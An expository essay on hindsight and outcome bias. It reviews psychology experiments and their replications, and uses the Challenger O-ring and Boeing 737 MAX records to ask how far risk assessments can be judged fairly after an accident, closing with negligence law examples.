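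*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average *d* of 0.60. It also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) with 608 people and found a *d* of 0.40 for judgements about future events. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average *d* of about 0.39.

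In the most recent attempt, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got a *d* of 0.12, which corresponds to about 55% instead of 73%. They conclude that Fischhoff's experiment does not replicate well. The larger study by Chen and colleagues and the many experiments on other topics still make it likely that the effect exists, but an average of 0.39 is modest, and many people who know an outcome give the same estimate as people who don't.

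### One operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey tested whether people judge a decision more harshly after a bad result, even when they can see exactly what the decision-maker knew. They gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a series of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

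Each student saw every case with both endings, spaced well apart. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9%, and rated the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still favoured the successes. Four students who were sure they had ignored the outcome had also favoured the successes.

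*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could repeat an answer they had given for the other. The effect was larger than in the original study, with a *d* of 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did.

| Decision | Study | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
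|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses the operation | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician chooses the operation | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses the operation | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient chooses the operation | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the larger study, people who read that the patient died still considered the decision correct on average, though they were much less sure of it. Neither study had a group that read no ending, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from praise for successful decisions and how much from blame for failed ones.

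Almost all of the eight students had said that outcomes should not count, but only 44 people in the online study said so. The average answer online was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes should definitely count. Some people may have taken "the outcome" to mean the results that the physician could expect, which a good decision does have to consider. If they understood the question, most people don't share the principle that Baron and Hershey say they break. The 44 who did accept it still rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones, at 1.71 against 0.96.

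Real medical decisions may be more complicated than the ones described, so readers could take a death as a sign that the physician missed something. Baron and Hershey's third experiment avoids this problem. A man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so it is a reasonable choice, and he can't find out anything more about it. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the certain $200, they rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

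Baron and Hershey suspected that knowing the outcome draws people's attention to the arguments on one side. After a death on the operating table, for instance, people would give more weight to the 8% risk. They asked people to rate the importance of each argument and found this pattern for some decisions but not others, so the shift in attention can't be the whole explanation.

Outcome bias may not affect every kind of judgment. In 2010, Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that people's ratings of how ethical a decision was also depended on an outcome determined by chance. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes an attempt to repeat one of their studies, and its main planned analysis did not confirm the result.

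### Near misses

Good luck can also make a careless decision look sound. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), with participants who included NASA staff. They described a manager who was short of time on an unmanned space mission, skipped a review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

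Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure. Yet the lucky escape and the failure both showed that the flaw he ignored was real, and they differed only in the position of the sun. The smooth mission did not show whether there was a flaw.

If a backup system had saved the spacecraft, that would have been some evidence that the engineers had planned well. Instead, it survived because the sun was in the right place, which nobody had planned for. After a near miss, a reviewer therefore has to ask what stopped it from becoming an accident. When Aloha's mechanics found a 7.5-inch crack on another of the airline's planes, they could have read it as proof that inspections worked or as a warning about every old joint in the fleet. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a company that counts them as successes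 discards most of the evidence it will ever get about its risk assessments.

### A flood in Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski came closest to recreating an accident inquiry. They showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river freezes in winter and boats stop running, so the bridge needs no operator to let them through. But ice or debris could jam under the bridge and flood the land upstream, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge.

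Twenty-five students watched a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire a winter operator. The other 51 watched a trial in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The city had not hired an operator, and a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter. The six witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in both versions.

All the students applied the same rule, which comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if

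B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. An operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the city should hire one if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. The trial judge told the students to estimate this chance from the information available when the city made its decision.

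At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of the 51 (57%) found that the city should have hired the operator, so most of them would have ruled against a city that had followed the hearing's majority.

The students' risk estimates differed less between the hearing and the trial than their verdicts did. Combining the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report separately for students who wanted an operator and those who didn't gives about 9% a year at the hearing and 13% at the trial. Because the limit was 10%, a shift of four percentage points was enough to turn a minority in favor of an operator into a majority. Kamin and Rachlinski caution that some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to fit it.

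The researchers also point out weaknesses in the comparison. A trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a hearing doesn't. To keep the two versions alike, they left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove his case, which may have enlarged the difference. The students decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have.

The experiment doesn't settle which group was right about the river. A meteorologist testified that it had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. If a flood required a dangerously high river, this favours the students at the hearing, especially as not every high river would bring a jam. But with only five such years on record, the true rate could easily be above 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that the foresight estimates may be wrong, because people may underestimate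 the chance of things that haven't happened yet. They add that this wouldn't help the city, since courts are supposed to judge it by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

### Doctors, judges and coaches

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, whereas safety investigators have training and experience. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier researchers had found hindsight bias in surgeons appraising surgical cases and in physicians assessing a diagnosis. Kamin and Rachlinski also describe an experiment in which both students and adults on jury duty sympathised more with a man who sued over a police search if the police had found nothing, although the legality of a search does not depend on what the police find.

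Hindsight also affects professional judges. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). They described a case, told each judge that an appeal court had reached one of three outcomes, and asked which of the three had been most likely beforehand. The judges tended to choose the outcome they had been given. In later studies by the same researchers, however, judges deciding whether the police had grounds for a search largely disregarded what the search had found. Those rulings follow detailed legal rules, which may have helped.

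Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that senior doctors show less outcome bias than junior ones. They also cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it provided almost no evidence about the strategy. Experience may therefore weaken the bias without removing it, even in coaches who have seen luck decide hundreds of games.

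### When the outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept using the outcome to judge a decision when the judge knows less than the decision-maker did, because a bad outcome is then some evidence that the information the judge lacks was unfavourable. They say this matters most when decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew.

The outcome should therefore count for less as an inquiry proceeds. On the day a ferry sinks, a newspaper reader knows nothing about its risk assessment and has good reason to suspect it was bad. An investigator who has spent a year with the engineers' test reports and emails can judge their reasoning directly, so she has much less reason to rely on the sinking. If the company has destroyed its emails, she should rely on the sinking more.

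Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, used this point to criticise other researchers who had studied how people judge decisions by their results. They objected that these researchers had not shown such judgements to be biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, which here would mean arguing that bad decisions tend to end badly, this one ended badly, and so it was bad. That argument doesn't prove the decision was bad, but a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision whenever bad decisions end badly more often than good ones do. Lipshitz's complaint is still a useful warning, because the strength of that evidence depends on how common bad decisions are, as in the ferry calculation earlier.

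Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people use outcomes without deciding whether doing so is a bias. Many of these experiments fit that description, because they measure how far judgements shift without showing which judgement was correct.

In *Finding Error* (2003), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico distinguishes people who look back on their own estimate from people who judge someone else's. People who judge someone else's estimate can reasonably use the outcome to correct their own, and then use the corrected estimate as a clue to what the other person thought.

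The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, defines hindsight bias in terms of how strongly the decision-maker's evidence supported a claim. If S is the degree of that support and H is the fact that the claim turned out to be true, a judge has hindsight bias when

E(S | H) > E(S)

where E is the judge's expectation. In words, she thinks the evidence was stronger once she knows what happened. Hedden argues that this is often rational, for two reasons. The judge rarely has all the evidence that was available at the time, and since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the outcome is a clue to what is missing. And even with all the evidence in front of her, she may be unsure what it supports. In his example, someone analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember the right formula. One version puts the chance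 of cancer after exposure at 0.999 and the other at 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, it is reasonable to favour the first formula.

The Duluth trial is a good test of Hedden's argument. Suppose a juror can't tell whether the testimony points to a flood risk of 5% or 15% a year and gives each reading an even chance, so that her estimate is 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the risk is 15%. It therefore raises her confidence in that reading to 75% and her estimate to 12.5%. More generally, if her estimate is *m* and her uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of *s*, one flood in one winter should raise the estimate to

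*m* + *s*² ÷ *m*

The students' average estimate rose from 9% to 13%. An estimate would rise that much if *s* were about 6 percentage points, which is a plausible amount of doubt after half an hour of conflicting testimony. The size of the shift therefore doesn't prove that the students at the trial reasoned badly.

But whether the flood should change the juror's view of the city's decision depends on what she is unsure about. If she doubts her own reading of the testimony, Hedden's argument applies, and the flood can help her work out what the city should have concluded. If she understands the testimony perfectly and is unsure only about the river, the flood doesn't change the fact that the city's evidence supported 10%. It is evidence that the river is probably more dangerous than the testimony suggested. That is a reason to hire an operator next winter, but it doesn't show that the city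 was negligent, because an estimate can be inaccurate and still be justified.

Hedden admits that people can shift too far, or shift for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. His defence also doesn't cover some of the experiments. Nobody can learn anything about a fair roulette wheel with known odds from one spin, so the participants who rated the losing gambler lower made a mistake.

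### Attempts to reduce the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski gave half of the students at the trial extra instructions to counter hindsight bias. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood and that the city had paid someone to sit in a booth all winter. The instructions made almost no difference, as 56% of the students who received them found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

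Kamin and Rachlinski list other remedies that had failed, including warning people about the bias, urging them to try harder and rewarding unbiased answers. Exercises had worked better when people had to state reasons why something else might have happened, or list facts that supported other outcomes. The students at the trial only had to think about other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form on which jurors would write down the alternatives.

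Roese and Vohs also recommend considering other causes that could explain the outcome. People show more hindsight bias when they have a coherent story of what happened, because it makes the outcome seem inevitable. This is a problem for accident inquiries, whose job is to explain what happened. The dissertation *I knew it all along* reports that authors with more hindsight bias write more distorted articles, and that reading such an article can increase the reader's bias. Someone who learns about an accident only from the official report may therefore come to share its writers' sense that the accident was bound to happen.

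Written forecasts protect against false memories, because anyone can look up what a person predicted. Many scientists now register their predictions before they collect data, partly for this reason. It is less clear whether they need this protection. Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, write that people have simply assumed that researchers have hindsight bias about their own predictions. A written risk assessment likewise settles which risk the engineers stated, but people can still argue about whether they should have stated a different one.

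The most thorough remedy is to withhold the outcome from whoever judges the decision. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that one jury decides on negligence without knowing what happened, but they doubt it would work, since jurors can guess from the lawsuit that an accident occurred. If Hedden is right, withholding the outcome would also deprive jurors of useful evidence when the file is incomplete or hard to interpret.

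Unlike a court, an accident investigator can mix the file on a ferry that sank with files on ships still in service, remove everything written after the sinking, and ask outside engineers which risk assessments they would have rejected. If they reject the ferry's assessment no more often than the others, she has little ground for calling it unjustified. If they reject it more often without knowing that the ferry sank, their judgment can't be due to hindsight.

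## What the records of Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX show about judgement before the accident

Investigators who know how things ended can still limit themselves to documents written beforehand. They arrange memos, test results, meeting charts and risk calculations by date, and work out what the deciders knew, how they interpreted it and whom they told. A memo from 1978 needs separate treatment from testimony its author gives after a disaster in 1986, because knowledge of the disaster can influence only the testimony. Even investigators who use only the earlier documents know which part broke, and may read only the files about that part.

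The space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX suit the method because public inquiries got hold of so many internal papers.

### The joints in Challenger's boosters

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The boosters were built from stacked steel sections, and at each of the six "field joints" between sections, two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep the gas in. The second ring was a backup for the first.

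The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) traces the joint's history back to its design. The designers expected that no hot gas would reach the rings and that pressure would squeeze the joint shut, but in a 1977 test the joint bent open. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. A January 1978 memo, which Ray drafted and his branch chief signed, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not believe the test showed a serious problem.

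In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup, but admitted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after the pressure had passed 40% of its maximum. Marshall withdrew the classification in December 1982, but its managers and Thiokol's went on citing the second ring as a safeguard.

Gas first burned into an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, eroding it to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight. By 1984 Marshall was presenting the damage as acceptable, because analysis put the maximum possible erosion at 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches.

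In April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a booster's nozzle joint to a depth of 0.171 inches and reached the ring behind it. The latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070 inches. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for each of the next six flights.

### Vaughan's disagreement with the Commission

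The Commission wrote in the chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that "the decision to launch the Challenger was flawed." The officials who gave final approval didn't know about the recent O-ring trouble, the waivers or Thiokol's initial advice against launching, and the Commission thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. It thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk over time because they "got away with it last time", a phrase it took from the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members.

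The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the same archive for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people had mostly followed their rules, including the formal procedure for waivers, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Each time a flight came back with unexpected damage, engineers recorded it, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew again, and they came to expect that damage, so the next review judged new damage by a more lenient standard. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, and it can happen without anyone taking a risk they recognise as unreasonable.

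Documents from 1985 fit her account. In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion. They recommended speeding up work on a fix and said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime, provided the joints passed a leak check. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in July that a field joint might fail and kill the crew. Even he later testified to the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, meaning those that earlier flights had covered.

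Vaughan and the Commission partly disagree about whether people followed NASA's rules. The Commission cites a NASA requirement that launch constraints be reported to the next level of management, and this one never was. On that point the Commission's case looks stronger. But even if Vaughan is right that people followed the rules almost everywhere, their assessments could still be unjustified. If each new instance of damage raises the limit for acceptable damage, nobody can use the limit to detect that the joint is getting worse.

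By the summer of 1985, before the accident, there was already good reason to distrust the model, because the nozzle ring had lost more than twice as much rubber as the model allowed. The engineers blamed a leak check at too low a pressure, which could have missed a badly seated ring, and they had never found erosion deeper than 0.053 inches in the field joints. I think these reasons could justify a few more flights in familiar conditions while they looked for a cure, but they couldn't justify dropping the problem from the tracking system, as Thiokol proposed in December 1985. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had requested this while still looking for a solution, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

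NASA later went through a similar sequence with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the vehicle during launch. The foam had caused only minor damage on earlier flights, and managers came to assume the shuttle could withstand it, until a piece made a hole in Columbia's wing in 2003. Shields's *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales* quotes the investigating board, which wrote that each decision before the losses of Challenger and Columbia "seemed correct, routine, and indeed, insignificant and unremarkable".

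### The evening before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a night far below freezing at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers feared the cold would make the O-rings slower to seal. In a teleconference with NASA, they advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by part of their reasoning but would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour, and then recommended launching.

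The managers had compared the temperatures of flights that came back with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. According to the Commission, they left out the flights without damage, and including those flights shows that damage was much more common at lower temperatures. O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

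One of those twenty flights lost its boosters at sea, where nobody could inspect them, so 19 is the better number. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights out of 23 would include the four coldest is about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone dividing the flights into cold and warm has already seen which ones were damaged. The pattern is still strong, and all the data behind it were in the files that evening.

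Other evidence suggested that the joints could withstand cold. A table in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, 1988) lists three boosters that Thiokol had fired on the ground at joint temperatures between 40°F and 49°F without O-ring damage. But Thiokol assembled and fired these motors lying on their sides, and no rule required them to match a flight booster. They resemble the new, well-glued fuselage section that Boeing tested before the Aloha accident. A manager who relied on these firings would have been wrong, even though he could have cited three of them and the engineers had only one flight as cold as 53°F.

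### Calculating the risk from the earlier flights

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data that existed before Challenger's launch to work out what a competent analyst could have calculated the night before. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at the forecast temperature of 31°F. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced that chance to about 2%.

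They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. The audit committee did a similar calculation, which it offered only as an illustration of the technique. For boosters that had gone through the leak check at the usual pressure, its fitted curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where *p* is the chance that gas erodes the first ring of a given joint and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. This gives about 3% per joint at 70°F and 33% at 53°F. With six joints, that means two eroded rings at 53°F, which is what the coldest flight had. At 31°F the formula gives 95%.

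For a shuttle to be lost, gas that has eroded a joint's first ring must also get past it, erode the second ring and make that ring fail. From earlier flights, the committee estimated the chance of gas getting past the first ring, and of it then eroding the second, at about 29% each. It had no data for the last step, because no second ring had ever failed. If an eroded second ring fails a quarter of the time, the committee's 90% interval for losing at least one of the six joints runs from 1% to 12%. Boisjoly had written in 1985 that it would be a "jump ball" whether a field joint held once the first ring had failed. If we take this as a 50% chance of failure at the last step, the same formula gives an interval of 2% to 22%. Even the low end is a large risk to take with seven lives to save a day or two.

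All of these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. Earlier flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F, so 31°F was 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that other curves fit the flight data about as well but give quite different estimates at 31°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the extrapolation "enormous" and consider logistic regression unsuitable for it. They propose combining the flight data with engineers' judgement.

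Draper (1995) tested how much the objection matters. He started by treating six models as equally likely, then calculated how likely each was given the 23 flights.

| Model of how erosion depends on conditions | Average chance of erosion per joint at 31°F | Probability of the model after the 23 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 97% | 28% |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 90% | 29% |
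| Temperature, probit curve | 85% | 30% |
| Temperature and leak-check pressure | 88% | 6% |
| Temperature and its square | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

Five of the models are almost impossible to tell apart between 53°F and 81°F but diverge in the cold. The flight data almost rule out the only model in which cold is harmless. Taking all six together, Draper found the same average chance of erosion as Dalal and his colleagues, 88%, but his 90% interval was wider, running from 33% to 100% where theirs ran from 50% to 100%. His analysis gives about as much information as observing one joint at 31°F would.

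The extrapolation objection therefore weakens the 13% figure without helping the case for launching. If nobody could say how the joint would behave at 31°F, the managers couldn't say it was safe. Thiokol's engineers reached the right conclusion without any regression when they advised NASA to stay within the temperatures at which it had already flown.

Hindsight may still have affected the choice of what to analyse, because the statisticians already knew that temperature was the suspect. An engineer looking for the cause of the erosion in 1985 would also have had good reason to suspect the leak check, because the damage had become more frequent after Thiokol raised the test pressure. The audit committee found no significant effect of pressure in the field joints once it had taken temperature into account. Thiokol's engineers had also identified temperature as a factor about a year before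 the accident, in a February 1985 briefing which stated that cold made it more likely that gas would get past a ring. This removes most of the concern about hindsight.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman, who served on the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that people at NASA disagreed by a factor of about a thousand on the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

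The shuttle's record before Challenger was too short to show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of the risk was right. The chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss was 79% on the engineers' figure and practically 100% on the managers'. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, after those flights, have given the managers' figure a probability of only about 56%. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% on the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers', so the accident favours the engineers' figure by roughly 900 to 1.

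Feynman wrote after the accident, so the engineers may have made their estimates gloomier in hindsight. An independent check on those estimates is the long-run failure rate of mature solid rocket motors, which the audit committee gives as 1 in 50, or about 1 in 25 for a vehicle with two of them. Anyone at NASA who started from the history of other rockets would have needed strong evidence to estimate the risk at 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 100,000.

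NASA had little such evidence because it preferred engineering judgement to calculated probabilities and did not collect the data needed to calculate them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything."

### The certification of MCAS

NASA had no credible numerical estimate of the risk before the Challenger accident. For the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculated one between the first crash and the second.

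Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than older 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise when it was already pointing steeply up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS repeatedly until the plane dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

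Boeing's safety assessment classified a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement and correct it promptly. When the NTSB reviewed this assumption in 2019, it found that Boeing had set off MCAS in a simulator to see how pilots would react, but had not simulated the sensor fault behind it. Such a fault also shakes the control column and produces false speed and altitude warnings, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem than the Lion Air crew.

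Some of the best evidence against the assumption dates from before either crash. The US House committee that investigated the MAX reported in 2020 that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. The response time assumed in federal guidance was four seconds or less. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. The following year Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum distance it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

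The slow response in the test and the emailed question both concerned the assumption on which the "major" rating depended. One slow response doesn't show how most pilots would do, and a big company's email archive probably contains a worried question about nearly every system on a plane, but Boeing could have checked the assumption cheaply by simulating the whole fault. Neither the test nor the question required any knowledge of the crashes. Although the FAA found the design compliant, I think the assessment was unjustified by the time the agency certified the plane in 2017.

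### The estimate of 15 crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the fault and switch off the motor that moves the tail. On 3 December 2018 its staff estimated that if Boeing never changed the software, there would be about 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 planes flying for several decades. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, the calculation also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly.

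The FAA let the plane keep flying. It regarded the instructions to pilots as adequate for the time being, and Boeing expected to deliver new software within months. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane.

The estimate became public at a House hearing in December 2019. DeFazio accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. The agency's new head, Steve Dickson, conceded that the decision's result had not been satisfactory. A newspaper reader could easily conclude that the FAA had foreseen the second crash and done nothing.

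But the figure covered decades of flying by a fleet that mostly hadn't been built yet. If each of the 4,800 planes flies for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 plane-years of service. Around 350 planes were flying that winter, and the second crash came 14 weeks after the estimate. By the FAA's number, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%. If Boeing had finished the software in April without another crash, the calculation would probably not have become public.

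Whether avoiding a grounding justified a 1% chance of killing a planeload of people can be judged without knowing what happened in March. The 1% figure was doubtful from the start. It implied that 99 in 100 crews would recover from the fault, but by December 2018 the FAA knew of two crews that had faced it in service, on the same Lion Air plane on consecutive days, and only the first had recovered.

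The FAA could reply that neither crew had received its instructions, and that two flights are a tiny sample. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how much the instructions would help, and nobody had measured that by putting ordinary crews through the complete fault. If 20 crews in 100 would still fail, instead of the one the FAA assumed, the chance of a crash that winter was closer to 20%. The second crash makes this higher figure much more believable, because a crash was about 20 times more likely under it than under the FAA's figure. But the weakness of the FAA's assumption was already visible in December, before that crash.

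### Decisions that nobody investigates

In both cases, researchers started from an accident and found earlier warnings. They face the same problem Turner did with his inquiry reports, because similar warnings may also have come before launches and flights that went well. Hardy testified that the argument with Thiokol was similar to discussions before many earlier launches. He had an interest in making it sound ordinary, but if he was right, a heated argument the night before a launch was a poor sign of danger. Someone judging the FAA would likewise want to see its estimates for other aircraft that it left in service while the manufacturer worked on a repair. If many of those were as high as 15, the MAX decision was routine, whether or not it was sound.

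The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and missed the effect of temperature. A researcher who looks only at accidents selects cases in the same way, but can make the opposite mistake and see a pattern where there is none.

The shuttle programme supplies part of the missing comparison. The Commission read what NASA and Thiokol had presented about O-rings before every flight, and found the same cursory treatment before many flights that landed safely. Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six successful flights and testified that he had also waived it for Challenger, so one of the seven flights with a waiver was lost. That rate is far too high to dismiss, but an observer who predicted disaster at each waiver would have been wrong six times running. Vaughan could see that the last decision resembled the earlier ones because she had also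 followed the joint through years of successful launches. Unlike the waivers, temperature separated flights with O-ring damage from those without it fairly well before anyone died, and Challenger's launch was colder than all of them.

These comparisons cover one part of one vehicle and leave out disputes about the shuttle's engines, brakes and heat shield, where an equally worried engineer may have been wrong. A fuller study would draw decisions at random from the archive, whether or not an accident followed, and count the objections, waivers and failed predictions before each. Experiments on near misses, such as the one with the skipped review on a space mission, can control the outcome, but they use invented decisions.

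Shields, who spent thirty years in the nuclear industry, wants organisations to employ experienced people whose only job is to look for accidents waiting to happen. He admires Bryce McCormick, an airline pilot who noticed while training on the DC-10 that its three hydraulic systems all ran through the same part of the hold. McCormick taught himself to steer the plane with its engines alone, and soon afterwards had to do it with passengers on board. This is a good example of judgement before the event, but we can't tell from such stories how often a worry like McCormick's turns out to be right, because books about disasters leave out the pilots who practised just as hard for failures that never came.

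## How inquiries and courts decide that an assessment was inadequate

A court has to decide whether anyone was at fault, and governments usually expect an official inquiry to decide too, whereas historians of the Challenger launch can leave the question open. Two European verdicts are worth comparing because the people who reached them claimed to judge a risk assessment and not the disaster that followed it. In 2009 the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave condemned the safety case of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod that had caught fire over Afghanistan. In 2012 an Italian judge convicted six scientists and a government official over how they had assessed the earthquake danger in the town of L'Aquila. Two years later an appeal court cleared all six scientists.

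### The negligence standard

Both verdicts were based on a version of the legal test of negligence. A person is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person in her position would have taken, given what that person could have known at the time. This test is close to asking whether an assessment was justified. Someone who sues must also show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and that the carelessness caused her harm. So the accident matters to the case, but it isn't supposed to influence the finding of carelessness.

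The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* shows the test working as intended. In 1947 a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two hospital patients. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors first learned of that danger from a book published in 1951. In 1954 the Court of Appeal found no negligence in what Downer would call an epistemic accident. Lord Denning wrote that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and added that a hospital that did the same thing after the 1951 warning would be negligent.

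Experts often disagree about what was reasonable. Under a test that English courts have applied since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* in 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The test protects honest minority opinions, but it can also excuse carelessness that has spread through a whole profession. In a 1932 American case, judges did not accept common practice as an excuse. They held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to pick up weather warnings, even though hardly any other owners supplied one.

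Courts try to keep later knowledge out of their judgments in several ways. Expert witnesses testify to what the profession knew on a given date. American federal courts don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. Judges publish their reasons, which a higher court can check. Judges also tell jurors to ignore hindsight, though in the experiment with the flooded bakery that instruction made almost no difference.

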